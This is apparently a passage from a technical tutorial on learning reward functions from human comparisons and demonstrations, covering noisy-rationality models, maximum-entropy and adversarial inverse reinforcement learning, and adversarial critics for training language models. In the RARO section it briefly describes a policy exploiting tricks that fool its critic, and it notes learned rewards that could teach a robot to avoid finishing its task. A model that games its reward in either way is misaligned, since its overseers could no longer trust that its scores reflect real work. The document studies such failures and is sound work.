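At β = 0.1, the operator picks routes almost at random. She often demonstrates a middling route such as C, which tells the learner almost nothing about λ because people with very different values of λ would show it about equally often. A comparison of A with E removes the middling routes and leaves the two that are most informative about how she feels about close passes. At β = 10, she nearly always shows the best route, and the longer list of routes available in a demonstration becomes an advantage.

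Ghosal and colleagues explain the effect in much the same way. In a toy problem of their own, they also find that comparisons work less well when the reward could vary in many ways, because the learner may lack the information to choose which two options to offer, and the person may be indifferent between them. Comparisons therefore do best when the person is unreliable and the learner already has enough information to narrow down what to ask about.

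### Overestimating β, and how to measure it

Many learners assume β = 1 for every person and every kind of feedback. If the true value is lower, the learner takes mistakes for preferences.

Suppose λ is 2.5. Route C's total is then 18 minutes and A's is 20, where lower is better, but the operator demonstrates A by mistake. Under the true reward, the probability of this is at most exp(−2β). If the learner assumes β = 1, that is at most 14%, so the true λ remains a serious possibility. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is at most 1 in 22,000, so the learner all but rules out the true λ and becomes confident that she cares little about close passes.

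Underestimating β does less damage than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. A low value mainly leaves the learner less certain than it could be. In their simulations, overestimates raised regret much more than underestimates did, so they advise guessing low when nobody has measured β.

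Measuring it takes a calibration phase:

1. Give the person a known reward. The courier's operator might have to act as if each close pass cost exactly 2 minutes.
2. Collect demonstrations and comparisons under that reward, and keep them separate.
3. For each kind of feedback, find the β that makes the person's answers most probable. If she prefers the better route in 73% of comparisons where it is better by 2 minutes, her β for comparisons is about 0.5.
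4. Use each β when learning the real, unknown reward from that kind of feedback.

In simulation, 20 calibration answers recovered β with an average error of about 0.05. Calibration also helped with some systematic biases that the formula doesn't describe. When the simulated person was both short-sighted and swayed by extreme moments, calibration cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one. It did not help when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

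Ghosal and colleagues then tried the procedure on seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The marker moved six times a second, and if the person didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in the same direction. The comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each trajectory spent on each colour.

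For each reward, they fitted β on the other four, then tried to infer the reward from the person's feedback. Compared with assuming β = 1, this clearly reduced regret for demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes anyway. The improvement was most significant when the learner also chose which kind of feedback to use, because the fitted β lets it choose comparisons for a person who demonstrates badly.

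The study is small, and it compared an awkward way of demonstrating with an easy way of comparing, so it can't show whether demonstrations or comparisons are better in general. It also relied on people's ability to adopt a reward that someone else gave them. Ghosal and colleagues note that this kind of calibration has worked in some settings, such as a driving simulator, but may be difficult in others. They also left out the time and effort each question takes, which a designer could record during calibration with little extra work.

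### Choosing the next question

The learner can also use the formula for information to choose its next question. It keeps a probability distribution over rewards, calculates the expected information from every question it could ask, asks the one with the most, and updates the distribution with the answer. This is called choosing by *expected information gain*. It favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person can give reliably. A question the person would answer at random has an expected information gain of zero, however unsure the learner is.

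Jeon and colleagues point out that their framework lets a learner compare kinds of feedback in this way while accounting for their costs. They tested this with simulated people who made no errors, using four gridworlds for learning and four for testing. Their measure was a related one, how far a question would shrink the set of possible rewards. Over ten questions, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached it in fewer questions than comparisons alone.

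*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) supports the same order with a proof that asking for demonstrations first, and then choosing comparisons by information gain, gives at least as much information as the reverse. The proof doesn't show that a demonstration is worth asking for, and it may not be if the demonstrator is unreliable.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and approval or disapproval. It was tested on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In the three problems that allowed demonstrations, the system asked for one and then switched almost entirely to comparisons. On average it learned better than a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every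 question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration would largely repeat the first, just as the courier's operator would show C again. However, the simulated teacher was highly reliable, which favours starting with a demonstration.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also ran a version that took costs into account. They set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and an approval at 5, and the system then asked for approval more often. However, it divided the information by the logarithm of the cost, which reduces the differences, so a demonstration cost twice as much as a comparison but needed only 30% more information to be chosen. A designer who wants the most information per minute should divide the information by the number of minutes, not by its logarithm.

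Calculating information gain is straightforward for a reward with a few weights. The learner draws many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and looks for a question where each set strongly predicts an answer but the predictions differ. A neural-network reward model may have millions of weights, so researchers usually train several networks instead and compare their predictions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks the uncertainty in a much smaller set of numbers that control the network. On standard simulated control tasks, this method needed no more comparisons than four alternative methods and ran faster. Choosing comparisons well is especially useful for neural-network models because each answer gives at most one bit of information and training can take thousands of answers.

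A learner can only ask about the features included in its reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test in which 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. When one of the three features that mattered was missing from the robot's reward, the robot performed worse as it received more answers, because it attributed every choice to the other two. If the courier's operator also disliked hills, the learner would make the same mistake with λ.

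People may also demonstrate some features carefully and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee but seldom thinks about keeping the mug away from people. An ordinary learner would infer that distance from people hardly matters, and would use up its first questions correcting that estimate.

Their method sorts the features into three groups after the demonstrations. It keeps what the robot learned about features that the person handled consistently. For features that the person neglected, it discards what the robot learned and starts again from complete uncertainty. A language model identifies irrelevant features, and the method sets their weights close to zero. Choosing comparisons by information gain then leads to ones whose options differ in the neglected features, because those are the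 features the robot is uncertain about. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

In simulation, the revised starting point raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 13% on average after five comparisons, and by up to 31%, relative to ordinary information gain. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in that study, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself. When explanations continued for too long, simulated people who attended only to the neglected feature gave the robot no information about how to weigh it against the others, and in some settings performance began to fall.

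Merker and colleagues also checked whether comparisons are less work, using workload ratings from the participants and from 12 other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7. Excluding physical demand, average workload was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance, so there was no clear sign that comparisons were easier to think about.

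## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and how it goes wrong

A team with demonstrations can either train a policy to copy them, or infer a reward from them and train the policy on that reward. For robots, games and simulated control, the choice depends largely on how many demonstrations there are and whether the policy can practise somewhere safe.

### Copying or inferring

Copying demonstrations is simpler than learning a reward from them, but small errors compound. Suppose a copied driving policy makes one wrong move in every 1,000 decisions while it is in familiar situations. The demonstrations don't show what to do after a wrong move, so in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. A drive of 100 decisions then contains about 5 wrong ones on average, and a drive of 1,000 contains about 368. A policy that recovered immediately would average 0.1 wrong decisions on the shorter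 drive and 1 on the longer one.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reduces this problem because the policy practises during training. If it drifts out of its lane, it scores badly for the rest of the drive, so it learns to stay in its lane and to return if it drifts out. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) compared copying with GAIL, their own method related to IRL, on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, copying never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. With enough demonstrations, copying performed satisfactorily on four other movement tasks. On a task called Reacher, it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

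The experts in these tests were policies trained on each task's true reward, so their demonstrations were probably more consistent than a person's would be. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn the task from the true reward. IRL can need even more. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) explains that each round involves fitting a reward and then solving a reinforcement learning problem.

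Copying has improved since then. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. In one task, a robot arm has to push two blocks into two target zones, which it can do in several ways. An ordinary copier, which tends to average these strategies, succeeded 34% of the time. A diffusion policy trained on the same expert demonstrations succeeded 84% of the time, but it did worse than the ordinary copier at hammering a nail.

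Copying the demonstrations is a sensible first attempt if they are plentiful and the robot will work where people recorded them. Inferring a reward is worth the extra effort if the task is long and demonstrations are few, or if the robot has to work somewhere else. Some methods that need few demonstrations don't help with this choice. In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) train robots from five demonstrations, but the robots also receive the task's own reward, which a reward designer doesn't have.

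### Maximum-entropy IRL, one update at a time

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced what became the most popular approach to IRL. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists the feature totals of trajectory τ. The learner looks for a way of spreading probability over trajectories that gives the same average features as the demonstrations. Many ways do, so it picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even one and adds no preferences that the demonstrations don't require. When actions have predictable results, this turns out to be the noisy-choice formula, with β absorbed into the weights:

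P(τ) = exp(w · Φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · Φ) over all possible trajectories. The objective is to make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

L(w) = average of w · Φ over the demonstrations − log Z(w)

Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

gradient = demonstrator's feature averages − policy's feature averages

The first part comes from the first term of L. The second part is the slope of log Z(w), which works out as the average of Φ over all trajectories, weighted by their probability under the current weights. The algorithm repeats four steps:

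1. Work out the noisy policy that the formula predicts for the current weights.
2. Average each feature over that policy's trajectories.
3. Subtract these averages from the demonstrator's.
4. Multiply the differences by a step size and add them to the weights.

The courier robot's reward was −(minutes + λ × close passes). Suppose the operator demonstrates ten trips, taking route C six times and routes B and D twice each, so she averages 2 close passes per trip. For simplicity, we hold the weight on minutes at −1 and start with λ = 0. The formula then predicts that she will take the fastest route, A, 70% of the time and average 3.67 close passes per trip. The weight on close passes is −λ, and its gradient is 2 − 3.67 = −1.67. With a step size of 1, λ rises to 1.67.

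| Route | Close passes | Operator | Policy at λ = 0 | Policy at λ = 1.67 | Policy at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0% | 70% | 21% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 20% | 26% | 41% | 24% |
| C | 2 | 60% | 4% | 29% | 40% |
| D | 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| E | 0 | 0% | under 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Average close passes | | 2 | 3.67 | 2.74 | 2 |

The next two updates bring λ to 2.41 and 2.49, and it settles at 2.5, where the averages match. If the algorithm also adjusts the weight on minutes, it finds the same λ but infers that she is more reliable, with a β of about 2.5.

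If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages earns the same true reward as the demonstrator, even if the learned weights are wrong.

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards to calculate how often the policy uses each road. They applied it to Pittsburgh's road network, which has over 300,000 road segments, using GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The learned reward therefore predicted drivers' routes somewhat better than travel time did, but this doesn't show that it finds better routes.

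The formula needs changing when actions have uncertain results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster the other half. The simple formula treats the lucky outcome as something a person could choose for a small penalty of log 2, or about 0.7 points of reward. It can therefore predict that people will take the shortcut, and a learner that sees them avoid it has to attribute this to something other than the risk. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL corrects this by modeling each action as a noisy choice and averaging over what might happen next.

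### A reward of zero and other rewards that fit

Infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The most extreme is the zero reward that Ng and Russell identified, which fits any demonstration but is useless for training.

One remedy is to look for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues point out that no such reward may exist if the demonstrator is imperfect. Maximum-entropy IRL instead predicts random behaviour under the zero reward, so that reward explains purposeful behaviour poorly. For example, the courier operator's ten trips are about 150 times more probable with λ = 2.5 than with a reward of zero.

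This doesn't help to choose between rewards that predict the same behaviour, such as those that differ only in situations the demonstrations never reach. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) choose the reward that scores the demonstrators highest relative to a policy known to be bad, such as one that acts at random. That excludes any reward that scores the two equally.

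Ambiguity is easy to overlook because the trained policy can look fine. One warning sign is a learned reward that barely separates demonstrations from random behaviour. Another is that training twice from different random starting points produces rewards that rank new trajectories differently.

### Using a classifier as the reward

The original maximum-entropy IRL requires someone to choose the features, and it requires computing a new policy after every change to the reward weights. Adversarial methods replace the features with a neural network and alternate between updating the policy and the reward.

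In GAIL, the network is a classifier that estimates the probability that an action in a given situation came from the expert. The policy scores well when its actions get a high probability. Suppose the expert waits for the van at a junction 88% of the time and the policy waits 40% of the time. Given equal numbers of examples from each, the best classifier gives waiting a 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.40) = 0.69 probability of coming from the expert. For pushing in, the figure is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60) = 0.17. Training on these scores makes the policy wait more often.

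When the policy also waits 88% of the time, both figures become 0.5. The classifier can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert, so the reward it gives is constant. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reusable reward.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this with a method called AIRL, which builds the policy's own action probability π into the classifier:

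D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(action)]

D is the probability that the action came from the expert, and f is the part the network learns. When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(action). So f is log 0.88 = −0.13 for waiting and log 0.12 = −2.12 for pushing in. These values differ by about 2, the reward difference that produces an 88% preference in the noisy-choice formula. The network keeps this difference after the classifier can no longer separate expert and policy.

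With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on four standard control tasks, so keeping the reward reduced performance little, if at all.

### Rewards that work only where the robot learned them

In a task with many steps, the basic version of f scores an action partly by where it leads, which depends on the environment. If the only way through a maze is on the left, turning left gets a high score, and it keeps that score even after the opening moves to the right.

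Fu and colleagues tested this case. They learned rewards in a small maze, moved the walls and trained new policies on the old rewards. Rewards that scored actions sent the policy along the old path, which was now blocked. The version that transferred splits f into two parts:

f = g(situation) + γ × h(next situation) − h(situation)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The function h accounts for temporary bonuses for progress, and g, which doesn't take the action as an input, is the reward to reuse. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward depends only on the situation and the environment is deterministic and sufficiently connected. In the changed maze, only this version reached the goal consistently.

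They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The policy trained on g learned to crawl with the other two and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had trained on the intact robot scored −59 and didn't move forward. Because of the restriction, g can't penalize particular actions, such as those that waste effort. On one running task where the environment didn't change, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. A designer should use the restricted version when the goal depends on where things end up, and otherwise collect demonstrations in several environments.

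A policy can also learn the task from the rule that ends an attempt rather than from the learned reward. Gleave and Toyer report that a simulated hopping robot looks competent if it gets a fixed positive reward for every step until it falls. Some network designs force all learned rewards to have the same sign. An always-positive reward encourages the policy to prolong the attempt, which helps a hopping robot but could teach a delivery robot to avoid arriving if arrival ends the attempt. The easiest check is to replace the learned reward with a constant and train again. If the policy does as well, the demonstrations contributed nothing. Gleave and Toyer recommend giving every attempt the same length when comparing algorithms.

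### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods assume something about the demonstrator's mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this assumption can't be learned from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward, even after seeing what the person does in every possible situation.

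If the courier's operator always takes route A, she may plan well and care little about passing close to pedestrians. Or she may care a great deal but misjudge how near they are. If both explanations predict the same trips, observing more trips can't show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. One very simple explanation is that the operator is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Another is that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A third is that she wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, and any correct explanation has to contain at least that much information. The explanation most people would accept, with real goals and a list of human biases, is probably longer.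 The choice matters because a robot acting on the first explanation would copy her, while on the second it would have no reason to do anything, and on the third it would do the opposite of what she does.

One reply is that engineers never search through all possible explanations. A learner whose only features are minutes and close passes can't represent the goal of doing exactly what she does. This restriction is why IRL can work in practice, but the objection still holds, because the engineer chose the features and the formula for mistakes without deriving them from her behaviour.

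Another reply is to measure the mistakes separately, as Ghosal and colleagues did by giving people a known reward. This provides evidence about the planner, as long as people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. The project can also ask the operator what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so in principle the argument applies to it too, but the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easier to defend than the assumption that they drive optimally.

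The problem also matters less if the robot only has to reproduce her behaviour in the same town than if it should avoid her mistakes or work somewhere new. The argument therefore doesn't rule out learning rewards from demonstrations, but the designer has to choose and justify a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. If two plausible models lead to different policies, more demonstrations of the same kind may not show which model is right.

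### Imperfect demonstrators

Maximum-entropy IRL treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that many people share looks like a preference. Kim and colleagues point out that such methods tend to give high rewards to whatever appears often in the data. Suppose three courier operators always take route A and a fourth always takes E, for an average of 3 close passes. With the weight on minutes still fixed, the algorithm infers a λ of about 1.3 and chooses route B. Recruiting more operators like the fourth would raise λ, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

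Kim and colleagues instead ask for an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Suppose the project knows that no operator loses more than 2 minutes, counting each close pass as λ minutes. Route A is within 2 minutes of the best route only if λ is at most 2.5, and Route E only if λ is at least 2.5. So λ must be exactly 2.5, and the best route is C, which nobody demonstrated. With a limit of 3 minutes, λ could be anywhere from 2 to 3, and C would still be best. With a limit of 1 minute, no λ fits both routes, so the project would at least learn that the limit is wrong.

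They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the top score under the learned reward, with 0 as the ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall barely changed for maximum-entropy IRL, from 0.56 to 0.55, but dropped from 0.39 to 0.04 for the new method. In a small test with a language model and five arithmetic tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool, the new method scored the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

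The results are strong for demonstrators with complementary skills, but the demonstrators were simulated, and in a real project we rarely know how much each person loses. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

Another option is to filter the demonstrations before learning from them. Yang and colleagues used hand-written rules to judge each action from measurements such as the distance to an object. When 23% of the selected data came from the expert, a policy trained by ordinary imitation swept a block to its target 53% of the time. Stricter selection raised the expert share to 84% and the success rate to 95%, even though it left less data.

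Their full method also turns the rules' output into short descriptions of what stage the task has reached, whether the action was good and how to correct it. It then trains the policy to act in ways that fit the expert's descriptions. On a box-closing task, this raised success with the poorest data from 50% to 71%. But someone has to write the rules for each task, which is close to writing a reward by hand. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the descriptions instead, the policy succeeded 55% of the time, about the same as the 56% with randomly shuffled descriptions, though newer models may do better.

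Sometimes the error comes from equipment that limits what the demonstrator can do. If the courier's remote control has a battery that lasts 12 minutes, the operator can demonstrate only routes A and B. A learner that assumes all five routes were available will take her choice of B to mean that λ is between 1 and 2. With the correct list of options, it would conclude only that λ is above 1. This may be the problem if demonstrators are unhappy with their own recordings or behave differently with another controller. The designer can limit the learner's list to what the controls allow, or find better controls.

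### Disasters and recoveries

Good drivers seldom crash, so we can learn little from recordings of them about how bad a crash is. If a driver makes 3,000 trips without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they crash on fewer than about one trip in 1,000. Any crash penalty above some minimum would explain those trips.

IRL can still learn that crashes are bad if the policy itself crashes during training. If crashes are one of the features, the demonstrator's average crash count is zero and the policy's is above zero, so every update increases the penalty. The noisy policy never stops crashing entirely, so the penalty keeps growing, and its final size depends on when training ends or on a limit the engineer sets. If crashes aren't a feature, or the policy doesn't crash in training, nothing lowers the reward for crashing. A designer should therefore test the reward on simulated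 crashes and set the most serious penalties separately. Learning from the policy's own crashes also requires a simulator, because few projects can allow real crashes.

Demonstrations often lack recoveries for a similar reason. A driver who stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back from the verge, or whether stopping there is better than swerving. IRL lets the policy practise returning, but the demonstrations give little evidence of which way of returning is best. People can start some demonstrations from awkward positions. They can also let the policy drive and show the right action in the situations it gets into. Ho and Ermon expect this approach to reduce both the demonstrations and the practice needed if it is combined with a good model of the environment. Comparing two poor attempts provides the same kind of information without anyone having to demonstrate from the verge.

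### Doing better than the demonstrator

Maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL are both designed to match the demonstrator, so performance tends to stop near the demonstrator's level. Matching the demonstrator's feature averages guarantees only a reward equal to the demonstrator's.

A learned reward can still lead to better behaviour than the demonstrator's if the demonstrator's mistakes are mostly random. With λ = 2.5, the courier operator's ten trips averaged 18.2 minutes, counting close passes. The noisy policy that best explains them averages about 18.5. A robot that uses the same reward but always takes the best route chooses C every time, for a total of 18 minutes per trip. The gain is larger when demonstrators have different strengths, as in Kim and colleagues' grid. Ranking demonstrations from worse to better can also help a learner outperform the best one.

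None of this works if the mistakes are systematic and the learner has no information about them. If every operator overestimates how close pedestrians are, the learned λ will be too high, and a better optimiser will take the resulting detours more consistently. To check for such mistakes, the project can show people the policy's attempts alongside the demonstrations. If people prefer an attempt to a demonstration but the learned reward scores the attempt lower, the reward probably reflects one of the demonstrators' mistakes.

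## Learning a reward from expert answers when training language models

People have already written many of the answers developers want from a language model. Published poems, abstracts of funded grants and highly rated replies on question-and-answer sites are cheap to collect and can serve as demonstrations. Few of these writing tasks have a verifier, and hiring experts to compare thousands of answers is expensive. The developer can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on the existing answers, or infer a reward from them and train the model on that reward.

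### What an answer leaves out

An expert's answer rarely includes the work that led to it. If the puzzle is to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, a solver might try twenty combinations before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), but the recorded answer is only that expression. SFT makes the model more likely to reply with the expression, but doesn't teach it to try combinations and reject the ones that fail.

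Language models can write out such reasoning before they answer, and an ideal form of SFT would train the reasoning too. It would raise the total probability of reaching the expert's answer by any route:

P(answer) = sum over all possible reasoning of [P(reasoning) × P(answer after that reasoning)]

There are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up. As a shortcut, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had a small model write a justification for each expert answer, then fine-tuned it on the justifications and answers together. The model solved only 12.5% of these puzzles, compared with 40.7% after ordinary SFT, probably because its justifications were poor.

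The problem is starker in multiplication. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 20,000 products of four-digit numbers, and it got 0.5% of new products right. When they trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers, it got 94% right. The comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned model had to answer immediately while the other could write out its working, but the example answers contained no working for the fine-tuned model to copy.

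SFT did much better on a chemistry task, where an 8-billion-parameter model had to convert a text code for a molecule into its formula. SFT reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for reinforcement learning with a verifier. It would have been hard to predict which of the two tasks suited SFT, and trying SFT takes few resources, so it makes sense to start with it.

### Training a policy and a critic together

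Cai and colleagues' own method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), infers a reward from expert answers alone. Like GAIL, it trains a policy to produce answers that a classifier can't tell from the expert's. In RARO the classifier is a language model, called the *critic*, which reasons in writing before it decides. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at each question, writing its reasoning first and then an answer.
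2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, but not the policy's reasoning. It picks the answer it takes to be the expert's, or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.
4. The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's.
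5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts and judgements more probable.

The tie option matters most when the policy has become good. If the two answers are equally good and the critic has to choose, it can only guess, so the policy scores 0 or 1 at random for the same quality of work. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it does better on average by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure.

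The policy can also find a trick that works on the current critic, drop it when the critic learns to detect it, and return to it once the critic no longer detects it. To counter this, half of the pairs that the critic trains on come from a *replay buffer*, a store of the policy's earlier answers.

The update follows the same rule as maximum-entropy IRL, with expert answers in place of demonstrated trajectories. Cai and colleagues derive this for a critic that takes one answer at a time. That critic gave noisy rewards in practice, so they switched to one that takes pairs of answers. The derivation doesn't cover the paired version.

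### RARO against SFT and a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using small models from the open Qwen2.5 family. Countdown is the number puzzle above, with about 130,000 problems and answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The third task was writing poetry, based on about 40,000 published poems. For each poem, GPT-5 wrote a request that the poem might have answered. GPT-5 also judged whether the policy's poem was better than the original.

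| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all three tasks and came close to training with the verifier on Countdown. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on preferences. In this comparison, the expert's answer was always labelled as better than the policy's, without human judges, so the DPO results provide little evidence about real preference data.

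The gain on Countdown seems to come from reasoning. The trained policy tries a combination, writes that the result is too high or too low, and tries another. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than the SFT model. With 4,096 tokens, it solved 61.3%, while the SFT model solved 40.7% regardless of the limit.

Cai and colleagues tested which parts of RARO matter by removing one at a time and retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. SFT scored 35.7% at this size.

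| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before deciding | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

RARO was no better than SFT when either the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning was removed. A critic that couldn't reason output a tie every time, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic also ended up outputting ties. The effects of the tie option and the shared model are less certain, because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

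RARO also takes more compute than SFT. The researchers used 32 high-end GPUs to train the largest policy with RARO and 8 for SFT. On Countdown, RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, because the critic has to learn before its judgements are useful. On poetry, the scores of both policy and critic kept oscillating.

### Whether the critic learns quality or authorship

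The critic is trained to distinguish expert answers from the policy's, and it can do so using features other than quality. Suppose 80% of the expert answers to legal questions cite a statute by number, and 20% of the policy's do. A critic that checks only for citations, and not whether the statute is relevant, will usually identify the expert answer, so the policy learns to cite statutes.

Once the policy also includes citations 80% of the time, they no longer help the critic tell its answers from the experts', and the critic has to find another difference. Bou and colleagues argue that this can work like a curriculum, in which the superficial differences disappear first and the critic then has to rely on deeper ones. This only works if the critic keeps training and can detect those deeper differences.

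If the judge stops training, the policy's answers can lose their variety. In one experiment, a policy wrote research abstracts from a prompt that didn't name a field, while all the real abstracts were biomedical. A fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared one real and one generated abstract and picked the one it judged to be real. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that trained alongside the policy instead, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start.

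The judge's ability mattered too. In Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge is a separate model that sees one answer at a time, and the reward is its estimate of the probability that the answer is real. On multiplication, a judge the same size as the policy brought accuracy to 86%, and one about seven times larger brought it to 95%, slightly above the 94% reached with the verifier. On a version of Countdown where a 1.7-billion-parameter policy writes its answer into a program, a judge of equal size brought the average score to 0.72 and a 32-billion-parameter judge brought it to 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the verifier and 0.45 for SFT.

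These results are impressive, but RAL had advantages that other projects may lack. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the verifier versions. They also gave the judge the rules of Countdown, and a large model can partly check an expression against those rules without any expert answers, so it is unclear how much of the reward came from the expert answers rather than the judge's existing abilities.

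Another way to discourage the critic from judging by authorship is to change the groups it has to separate. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with R-AIRL, an adaptation of AIRL that uses demonstrations containing the expert's reasoning. The good group contains the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the same answer as the expert's. The bad group contains the policy's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. Both groups therefore include text from the expert and the policy, so the critic can't separate them by style alone.

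R-AIRL was compared with SFT on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations were human-written solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), AI-written medical reasoning that doctors had checked (MedReason), and AI-written reasoning about exam questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro).

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SFT | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
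| | R-AIRL | 85.8% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | SFT | 66.6% | 47.2% | 79.5% |
| | R-AIRL | 80.6% | 43.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | SFT | 76.6% | 53.9% | 67.4% |
| | R-AIRL | 90.4% | 55.6% | 69.2% |

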